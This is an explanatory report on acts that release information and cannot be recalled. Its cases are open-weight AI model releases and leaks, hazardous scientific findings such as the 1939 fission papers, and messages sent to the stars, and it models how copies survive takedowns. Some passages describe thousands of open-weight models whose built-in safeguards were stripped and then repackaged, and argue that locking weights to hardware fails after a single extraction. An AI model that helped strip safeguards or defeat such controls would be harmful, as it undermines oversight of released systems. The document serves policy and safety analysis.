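# Irreversible acts with almost no physical footprint: releasing model weights, publishing hazardous knowledge and messaging the stars

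## Acts that release information, and what it means to undo one

An informational act is one whose lasting effect is to give others information they did not have before, such as teaching a class or printing a weather forecast. Nearly all such acts do no harm, and many do good. A few, though, give strangers something that could help them cause serious damage, and nobody can reliably get it back. This problem is clearest when someone publishes the weights of an AI model, publishes a hazardous scientific finding, or sends a message to other stars.

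Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This is called an open-weight release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers) in 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the next day that users may modify the model and run it on their own machines. Weights can also get out through a leak or a theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights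 as of December 2025.

One hazardous finding that has been published is the genome of the influenza virus of 1918 and 1919, which probably killed more than 50 million people. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) listed it, along with the genomes of Ebola, Marburg and smallpox, as already in the public domain, and they are all still there fifteen years later. The sequence is short enough to print on a few pages, so it is easy to copy and share, though using it still takes a laboratory and a good deal of practical skill.

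The last kind is messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately transmitting signals meant for other civilisations. In November 1974, operators of the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a coded message lasting about three minutes towards M13, a star cluster roughly 25,000 light years away, and the message is still travelling.

Besides their effect, these acts share a small physical footprint, meaning the materials, energy, buildings, equipment and emissions that an act or its preparation requires and that an outsider could observe. A uranium enrichment plant has a large footprint. So does the training of a leading AI model, which according to Bengio and colleagues costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Releasing the finished model only requires uploading a folder, and 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to upload over a one-gigabit line. Almost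 all of the footprint comes from making the model, which a person who leaks or steals one has not had to do.

Acts with a small physical footprint usually have a short lead time, the interval between the first observable sign of an act and the point when nobody can stop it. An inspector may have years to stop a construction project, but hours at best to stop an upload, and only if they are already watching the right network connection.

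### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Recalling released information means removing every usable copy of it, so that things are as they were before the release. If a host takes a file off a website but a stranger has kept a copy, the host has not recalled the file, even if it is now much harder to find.

People who call a release of information irreversible may mean that they cannot collect the copies, that they cannot make anyone unlearn the knowledge, or that they cannot repair the harm. These are different claims, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion about what restraint can achieve. Manson (2007) studied how writers on sustainable development and the precautionary principle use the term. He separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. *Irreversible Loss* (Spiekermann, 2022) argues that a sensible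 conception of irreversibility can avoid the old objection that every process is irreversible in a certain sense, which would leave the word with nothing to distinguish. It also gives a prudential reason for avoiding irreversible losses, which is that doing so keeps people's options open while they are still uncertain.

Once model weights are public, Bengio and colleagues write, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. A radio signal is a clearer case, because it leaves at the speed of light and nothing the sender does later can overtake it. Paper documents can sometimes be recovered. For example, a ministry that lends out a single numbered document can check that it has been returned.

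People who have read a document still know what was in it after every copy is deleted. If it described a short genome or a general method, a competent reader may be able to write the essentials down again. Model weights are different, because nobody can memorise the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3. If every copy vanished, the model would be gone, but people would keep what they had learned from it or from the technical report that Moonshot published alongside it.

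Whether a release can be recalled and whether it does harm are separate questions. Suppose that a company's staff password appears on a public forum and thousands of people copy it. Nobody will ever collect those copies, but if the company changes the password within the hour, before anyone has used it, they become worthless and no harm is done. Now suppose that the company notices a day late, after someone has used the password to read patients' medical records and posted them. Changing the password still makes the copies worthless, but the patients cannot get their privacy back. The harm depends on how quickly the company can make the password useless and whether someone uses it first.

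Passwords are an easy case for the defender because they are designed to be changed. Nobody can issue a new human immune system or change Earth's position in the galaxy. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and an enforcer who hears that a release "cannot be undone" should ask which of the three things the speaker means. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when what can be done is not enough, and he adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. This uncertainty is very common with information. Someone who swears to have deleted a file may be telling the truth, but the person who has to accept the assurance usually cannot check.

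### Information hazards

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of harm comes from Bostrom. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable somebody to cause harm. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, which do plenty of damage but call for different remedies. He also sets aside the trivial case of words that are themselves deeds, such as a dictator's order to invade. He does not say how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore means that it carries a risk, but does not settle whether anyone should suppress it.

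Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of his forms matter for judging a release.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific, detailed content. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Model weights are an extreme case, because the file is useless without its particular numbers, and someone who has them needs very little explanation.

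An idea can be hazardous without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the general idea, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes a rival more likely to try it and to succeed. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb. Once people had seen that one worked, they knew the effort was not futile, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to fund it.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary who wants to do harm has to search a long list of possible methods, and experts who discuss one method with special alarm shorten that search. Bostrom points out that the better people who work on defence focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to the other side. "This is already on the internet" is therefore a weaker defence of republication than it sounds, because the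 people who might misuse the information may not have noticed it.

These forms need different handling. An editor can reduce a data hazard by cutting a sequence or a set of measurements from a paper, but cutting details doesn't reduce an idea hazard if the title announces the result. Enforcement can make an attention hazard worse, because a public order to remove a file draws attention to it, and an adversary who sees a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the information is valuable. Bostrom cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

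One release can involve all three at once: data, an idea and attention. Moonshot published weights, a technical report and three pieces of training software, and it presented Kimi K3 as the first open-source model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The weights are data, competitors learn from the claim to be first that such a release is feasible, and the news coverage supplies the attention. Deleting the weights would affect only the data, whether or not Kimi K3 is dangerous. A message to the stars fits the scheme less neatly. A hostile listener would have little use for the content, but could use the knowledge that somebody is there and in which direction. That is closest to an idea hazard, which can also do harm without detail.

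### Why acts of a few minutes worry people who think in millennia

Much of the interest in irreversible acts comes from philosophers who want humanity to settle very large questions slowly. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) reprinted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Toby Ord imagines a time when humanity has brought the risk of its own destruction low and can consider at leisure which future it wants. He calls this the Long Reflection. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests that it might last tens of thousands of years and come before any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. In an interview in the same collection, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery, so people now probably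 hold views that their descendants will find abominable. He therefore advises having "as little locked in as possible". This plan depends on nobody making an irreversible choice before the reflection ends. Settling another planet takes many people many years, and those who object can see it happening, but one operator can send a message to another star in an afternoon, and one employee can start uploading a file in minutes. If such acts can ever foreclose something important, everyone able to perform them has to hold back for as long as the reflection lasts, and one person's misjudgement is enough to end the arrangement.

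Very few releases come near that scale. Where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. They note that poorer institutions can study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Permanence protects these benefits too, since no developer can later take the model away. The long-term argument gives a reason to care about irreversible acts in general, but it does not show that any particular one is wrong.

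Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticizes the version of this argument in which present generations merely keep humanity alive and leave moral questions to wiser descendants. He says that if careful, modest people end up in charge, most bad futures have already been avoided. The danger is that things pass a point of no return by accident before such people have any control. Gloor is criticizing a ranking of causes, but his point also applies to publication, and it makes present restraint look more urgent.

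Robin Hanson raises the opposite objection, which is harder for anyone who has to enforce a restraint. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that a central power strong enough to impose a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in a single set of values. The worry is greater for acts with no physical footprint, because to stop them reliably an authority would have to watch people, files and conversations. MacAskill recognizes part of this problem. In passages Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, he acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions must be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He also says that certain forms of free speech would be crucial, since better ideas have to spread by persuasion. A regime that freely suppressed findings to protect the reflection would therefore damage it.

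One partial answer is to make restraints expire. Forethought, a research organisation, includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways of keeping options open in its series *Better Futures*. A hold on publication that lapses unless someone renews it would be one such commitment. Sunstein describes the underlying trade as giving something up to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known the option value of waiting. Whether that gain outweighs what is given up depends on the case.

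### The order of the questions

Anyone ruling on a release, or enforcing a rule against one, would do well to ask first whether the information can be recalled, and in which of the three senses. If it plainly can, the case is an ordinary one and mistakes are tolerable. If it can't, the next question is whether anyone would see the act coming, and how long beforehand. A transmitter under construction is much easier to notice than a file on a memory stick. When there are no visible preparations, a monitor can in practice watch only the people who hold the information and the channels it would have to pass through.

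It makes sense to ask whether the act should go ahead, and who is entitled to decide, only after answering the earlier questions, because those answers determine how much depends on the decision. If nobody can recall a release, and nobody would notice it until it was over, the only chance to judge it is beforehand. Some releases will happen anyway, because someone breaks the rules or the judge makes a mistake. The remaining questions are then what can still help, and who can still be helped in time.

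## Judging whether a released file or model can be recalled

Bengio and colleagues are generally right that nobody can recall public weights, but anyone responding to a release needs to know how soon recall becomes impossible and whether this release might still be recalled. Both depend on what other people do with the file in the hours and weeks after the upload.

The host of a released file or model can count downloads, but each one leaves a private copy on a disk that the host cannot inspect. Some downloaders upload the file again under another account or on another site, and this mirror stays up if the original disappears. Others convert the file. The usual conversion for AI models is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Others train the model further on their own data and publish the result. This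 derivative model has a new name, a new owner and slightly different weights, so a search for exact copies will miss it even though it can do most of what the original could.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and uses family trees to link each model to the one it came from. The tree that starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from Granite, thirteen by quantizing it and five by retraining it. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two. Removing those two early would have cut off most of the tree, but nobody could have known at the time which two they were.

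Models get harder to trace the further they are from the original. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive towards permissive terms down the family tree, sometimes in conflict with the parent's licence, and that documentation gets shorter. The trees also rely on uploaders to declare a model's parent, so they do not include derivatives whose makers don't mention their origin.

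### What an owner gives up with each download

When a company hosts a model, users send requests to the company's computers and the weights stay there. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the company can then do: monitor use, limit how many requests a user may send, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards, and shut the model down. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company can do none of these things with that copy.

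A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control only of the copies other people hold. If it also runs the model as a hosted service, it can still patch the service and ban customers. It can publish corrected weights too, but nobody with the old set has to install them. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, because most people want security updates for their browser. When a patch removes a dangerous ability from a model, the people who wanted that ability have a reason to refuse it.

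Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, but they accept the trade-off for weak models. Their argument about levers rests on who has the file, not on that policy or on whether downloaders mean harm.

### A simple model of surviving copies

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose that N copies of a file exist and that an enforcer deletes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are deleted is p^N. With p = 0.99, which is far better than any real campaign could expect, that chance is 0.37 for 100 copies and about 0.00004 for 1,000. On average, one copy survives out of 100 and ten survive out of 1,000. For even odds of deleting all 1,000, the enforcer's average miss rate could be no higher than about one copy in 1,400.

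In this model, complete deletion is most likely when N is very small. If a host's log shows three downloads, all by people the enforcer can name and telephone, the same p gives a 97 per cent chance. So the first step after an accidental release is to ask for the download log, and the second is to find out whether anyone on it has passed the file on.

The weakest assumption is that every copy has the same, independent chance of being deleted. The true chance of deleting them all can be higher or lower than this assumption implies. If there are 100 copies with an average deletion probability of 0.99, and a single host holds all of them and obeys a removal order with probability 0.99, the chance of deleting them all is 0.99. If 99 are certain to be deleted and the last belongs to someone who will never delete it, the average is still 0.99 but the chance of deleting them all is zero. Knowing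 whether any holder is out of reach is therefore much more useful to an enforcer than knowing the average success rate.

Copies also multiply. Suppose that each public copy stays up for 30 days before somebody removes it, and that people re-upload from it at random, once every 20 days on average. Each copy then leads to an average of 1.5 new ones before it is removed. Under these assumptions, a single copy and all its descendants have about a 42 per cent chance of disappearing by luck, but with ten starting copies the chance that all of them and their descendants disappear is only about 1 in 6,000. If each copy leads to more than one new copy on average, a population that starts with many copies usually persists.

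If the enforcer can halve the time to removal, to 15 days, the average number of new copies made from each copy falls to 0.75, and the public copies eventually disappear after about 40 in all, including the first ten. Faster removal can therefore end a file's public circulation even when no single removal is final. But these figures cover only public copies. Someone with a private copy on a disk can repost it years later, so clearing the public sites does not amount to recall.

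### Four attempts to withdraw a file

Meta's attempt to contain its LLaMA language models, which have 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, shows how much dependence between copies can help an enforcer, and the limits of that help. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, a 4chan user posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Users soon put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face. Vice reported that Meta was filing takedown requests, and in *Legal issue(s)* a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, invited Meta and one uploader to state their positions in public.

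In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta complained to GitHub about a single repository (a project folder on the site) called llama-dl. It alleged that all or most of the repository's forks, the copies other users had made within GitHub, infringed to the same extent. GitHub published the notice and reported that it had applied it to the entire network of 403 repositories, so one notice covered them all. If 403 holders had each decided separately whether to delete, with a probability p of 0.99 that each would, the chance of clearing every repository would have been under 2 per cent. The figure of 403 does not count copies of the weights, because Meta accused llama-dl of either hosting the model or helping people to download it. People could still share the BitTorrent package without GitHub.

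On 31 March the *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023) disputed the letter's claim and asked GitHub to reverse the removal, arguing that Meta could hold no copyright in a model trained on publicly available data. The DMCA is the American copyright law that gives owners this notice procedure. If courts accepted the argument, developers would lose their quickest tool for removing leaked weights from cooperative hosts.

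WizardLM-2 shows how little time there can be to recall a released model. Microsoft researchers published these language models in April 2024 and deleted them within hours. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. One of these copies, *alpindale/WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face, was still available on 26 July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The number of users is probably smaller, because one automated system can download the same files many times.

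Neither outlet reported that Microsoft asked the re-uploaders to take the model down, so the case shows the effect of deleting the original but little about what a determined effort to remove the copies could have achieved. Microsoft would have had a weak case anyway, because the surviving copy's page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute the material.

Trying to remove a file can also spread it further. AACS was the encryption system on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, and on 11 February 2007 a forum user published a 16-byte key that could unlock nearly every disc then on sale. For about two months the key stayed on a few websites. In mid-April the body that licensed AACS began sending letters demanding its removal. The news site Digg complied at first, but stopped removing the key on 1 May after users flooded its front page with it. By the end of that week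 a web search found almost 700,000 pages containing the key. EFF, a digital-rights group, noted that the key had also inspired a song, a quiz and T-shirts. In terms of the model, the letters raised the rate of re-uploading.

Chasing a 16-byte key was hopeless in any case. Princeton researchers argued on the blog Freedom to Tinker that if the licensing body couldn't stop people from sharing films of more than a gigabyte each, it had no hope of suppressing a number that fits on one line. Model weights are far larger, and fewer people will bother to keep a copy of a very large file. But volunteers kept the WizardLM-2 copy available even though it has 141 billion parameters.

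The fourth case includes a host that never deletes. Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, published files for 3D-printing a plastic single-shot pistol. According to Smithsonian Magazine, people downloaded the plans 100,000 times in the first two days. On 8 May 2013 the US State Department asked the group to take the files down, and it did so the next day. Macpherson (2013), in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*, reported that by 10 May the files were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site whose operators boasted that they had not removed a single file under outside pressure in nearly ten years. With such a host, p is zero for at least one copy, so an enforcer doesn't need to calculate any further.

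In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit also recorded that all the published gun files were still available on third-party sites, and Fortune (2018) wrote that they had never been out of circulation. Although the files can no longer be recalled, the legal argument continues, and the *Appendix Volume 2 of 2* (2026), filed with the US Supreme Court in August, still concerns printable gun files.

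But the government did manage to hold back files that were not yet public. Defense Distributed had more designs, and according to the Fifth Circuit it posted none of them while it sought approval. The group asked the court for permission to publish while the case went on. The judges refused, partly because new files would "remain online essentially forever" on foreign sites, in a passage quoted by the legal blog 600 Camp. One judge dissented strongly on free-speech grounds. The objection has force, since a court that weighs irreversibility this way will tend to side with the censor before it has heard the full case. Still, the majority's factual point is hard to fault, because a court can lift a ban later but cannot recall files once it has allowed their publication.

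### A count of repackaged models

These cases are famous because somebody tried to withdraw something and failed, which makes them a biased sample. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, September 2026) gives a broader count of models whose built-in safeguards somebody has removed. The team searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, found 17,727 candidate repositories, and used the AI model GPT-5 to narrow these to 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed versions that others had repackaged for ordinary computers, or about 2.4 repackaged copies for each original.

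The number of copies per model varies widely. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the repackaged copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, while at least 1,055 producers made the originals. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because the copies are in other people's accounts, in other formats and partly on other services. It also concludes that action against the few large repackagers would have more effect.

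The conclusion about persistence is an inference. 10a Labs counted what had appeared on Hugging Face but did not follow a set of models through a removal to see which copies were left. The nearest thing to a test in its data gives mixed evidence. Hugging Face no longer carries one of the three large accounts, which had published 936 of the repackaged copies, or 11 per cent of those in the data. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as downstream copies elsewhere, but gives no count of them. The 936 copies disappeared along with the account, which looks more like the case of the 403 GitHub repositories than like 936 independent deletions.

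The 2.4 also cannot be used in the re-uploading model as the average number of new copies. The model needs the number of new copies that each copy produces before somebody takes it down, but the 2.4 covers more than two years of repackaging, nearly all of it unconnected with any removal. 10a Labs describes other limits of the data. The counts are of repositories, so two of them may contain the same weights. They leave out Chinese hosts such as ModelScope, private repositories and direct downloads, which would all add to the number of copies. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

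### What a partial takedown achieves

Defenders of takedowns can reply that removing a file can reduce harm even if some copies survive. If people have to search for the file, judge whether a stranger's copy is genuine and work out how to run it, many will give up, which prevents any harm they would have done.

Some evidence suggests that convenience matters this much. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use the modified models. Of their introductory files, 43 per cent mention Ollama, a service that lets a user fetch and start a model with one command, and only 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, before the supply of modified models began to surge that November. So use seems to have followed ease of access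 more closely than the number of models available. This is a correlation in one market, and other things changed in 2025 too. Still, it suggests that a model removed from the easiest service would lose many of its casual users even if every file survived.

Figures for the effect of removal are much scarcer. TorrentFreak (2024) reported that copyright notices took down 20,517 GitHub projects in 2023. That shows that hosts act on notices in large numbers, but not how many people then found the same material elsewhere. The surviving WizardLM-2 copy has a monthly download count, but Microsoft's own page lasted only hours, so there is no normal month to compare it with. A regulator could do better with little effort. Before a removal, it could ask the host for the file's monthly downloads, and for several months afterwards it could add up the downloads of every copy it can find. The difference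 would overstate the fall in use because it misses private sharing, but it would be better evidence than the opinions people mostly rely on now.

How much a partial takedown helps also depends on who would do the harm. If thousands of people might make abusive images of their classmates, an extra hour of effort would stop a good share of them, because most have little patience. The same hour would make no difference to a trained group trying to build a weapon. Takedowns therefore protect best against common, smaller harms and least against the rare, very large ones that lead people to talk about irreversibility. Given what happened after the AACS letters, an enforcer would also do well to try a quiet request to a cooperative host before a public threat.

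### Weights that could be switched off

Some engineers would rather encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware could unlock them. If that worked, an owner could publish a model widely and still withdraw it, just as a company can change a leaked password.

Most of these schemes rest on a trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines this as a region of computation that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operating system cannot read what is inside. The chip can also sign a report on the software it is running, and a remote party can check the signature against the chip maker's records. A developer could use this process, called remote attestation, to release the decryption key only to a machine verified to be running approved software.

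*Tessera* (2026) describes such a design for AI chips in personal devices. The manufacturer gives each device a key pair and burns the private key into its chip. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the chosen device can decrypt it. A decryption unit sits between the device's memory and its AI processor, and a hardware firewall blocks the rest of the device from accessing the decrypted weights. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on any other device. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes similar hardware-bound licences, so that nobody can move the weights to another device. It describes the idea as novel as far as its authors know, although *Tessera* had tied a model's key to a single device four months earlier.

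All of this depends on assumptions about the hardware and the people who make it. *Tessera* needs a manufacturer that keeps no copy of the private keys it installs, and a chip that never leaks them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lists the layers that must be sound inside such an environment, from the firmware through the operating system's kernel to the application, and notes that a flaw in any of them can defeat the protection. It proposes building every layer from public source code so that outsiders can rebuild it and check that the result is identical. That lets them check which software is running, but it can't show that the software has no flaws.

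Papers disagree about whether present hardware is secure enough for revocable weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that developers can protect weights on today's machines without special chips, and cites two research frameworks that keep all or part of a model inside a protected region of the user's device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how chips could enforce rules on AI computing, judges that software relying on such protected regions is probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. This caution matters more than the frameworks for revocable weights, because people who run a model on their own device have that kind of access and can take as long as they like.

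The attacker also needs only one success. Suppose that 10,000 people receive a locked model and that each has one chance in 10,000 of extracting the plain weights. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.37, the same as the chance of deleting all 100 copies in the earlier example. After one extraction the plain file can spread like any other, and the locks on the remaining devices no longer protect the weights. A lock may still be worth having for a model that goes to fifty known hospitals, but it offers much less for one that goes to the general public.

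Locking a model to a device does not by itself let the owner revoke it. A device that has received the key can keep using it offline unless the key expires and the device must request a new one. If keys expire, the owner has to run a renewal service for as long as anyone uses the model, and users have to trust that the service will not refuse them for bad reasons. Users would also lose the permanent access that attracts many of them to open weights.

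AACS was a revocation scheme of this kind that was tested in practice. Its designers expected keys to leak, so they made it possible for new discs to refuse a compromised player. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* recounts that the licensing agreement gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice, and that the first discs to block the leaked keys came out about three months after the first player key leaked. The block worked on those keys, but a company in Antigua that sold copying software had secretly extracted another key and held it back until the old ones were blocked. It released a working update before the new discs officially went on sale. Discs already in people's homes could still be decrypted with the leaked key, because revocation applied only to discs not yet pressed.

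The same limit would apply to a model. Blocking a compromised device could protect the next version of the weights, but not the version the device had already unlocked. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has to build the lock before the first upload and keep every unencrypted copy in-house, including those its engineers use for training.

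## Judging whether published knowledge can be withdrawn

Nobody can encrypt a finding the way a developer can encrypt unreleased weights, because a finding is of no use until somebody understands it, and by then it is in that person's memory. People who never see the details may reach the same result on their own, and will do so sooner if they hear that somebody has succeeded, especially if the news hints at which approach worked.

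A published finding rarely contains everything its author knows. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and so store and copy it, but nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can. Reading a surgical textbook, for example, does not make someone a surgeon. Publication therefore does less harm when a text leaves out more of the skill needed to use it.

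Nuclear physics has a long record of people trying to hold findings back, and the first who tried had no government behind them.

### The fission papers of 1939

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus as it breaks up go on to break up others. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

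In January 1939 Szilard learned of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when neutrons strike them. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

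On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable asking him not to publish. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the Paris team assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March it published in *Nature* its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold them. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America,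 Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

The Paris team replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and on 7 April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. He disliked secrecy on principle. His team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They feared losing funding for work on nuclear power if others published first. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

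News reports had also misled the team. In February an American news agency had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons came seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction, but in March the agency wrongly described the Paris result as a confirmation of Washington's. To the French, the essential fact seemed to be public already. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*.

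On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Szilard's scheme had kept the Columbia papers out of print for a few weeks without delaying anyone.

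### The measurement that stayed secret

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept printing fission research. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which contained detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result would determine whether carbon could serve as a reactor's moderator, which slows neutrons so that the reaction can continue. They found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who settled such disputes at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

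Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians argue that German army officials knew purer carbon might work and rejected it as too expensive. If so, keeping the figure secret mattered less. Still, this is the best evidence from the fission years that withholding a result slowed a rival.

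Someone who didn't know about the secret could easily have revealed it. In late May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley that reported the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission.

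The protests over that letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system for withholding papers on fission. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send such papers to a committee, which circulated them by mail and decided which to withhold. He promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and a credit to their authors' public spirit. Young physicists' careers depended on publications, and Szilard had earlier suggested paying them to stay silent. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

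### How soon others would find it

Weart lists the discoveries behind the bomb, including several that their discoverers kept secret, and some of those secrets lasted longer than others. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor would run with a suitable moderator. They could calculate this from published facts, so hiding it protected little. Establishing that carbon was suitable, by contrast, took a difficult measurement, which the German team got wrong. An official judging a finding could ask whether a competent reader could derive it from what is already in print or would have to repeat a hard experiment.

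The number of people looking for a result matters too. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, and each would need five years on average to solve it alone, with an equal chance of success in every month. The first success will come after six months on average. If only one of the ten groups is hostile, it will still need five years on average, provided that the others keep quiet when they succeed. But if it hears that somebody has solved the problem, and this doubles its pace, the expected delay falls to two and a half years, even though nobody has disclosed any details.

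In March 1939 Szilard needed only Paris and Columbia to agree, because no other laboratories were then running that kind of experiment. Weart writes that the attempt came within an inch of success, which is fair about the negotiations. But the news of fission itself was already public, and other physicists would have looked for the neutrons sooner or later. Szilard could have gained at most some time, perhaps months. Physicists could not have used that time to remove the danger, as a software company can by patching a flaw, because they could not change how uranium behaves.

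### What silence told Soviet physicists

American secrecy was itself informative, but Soviet physicists had already learned from the open literature that military uses of atomic energy were worth pursuing. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to organise work on them. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) based the case on recent papers, most of which had appeared abroad, as well as on Soviet results.

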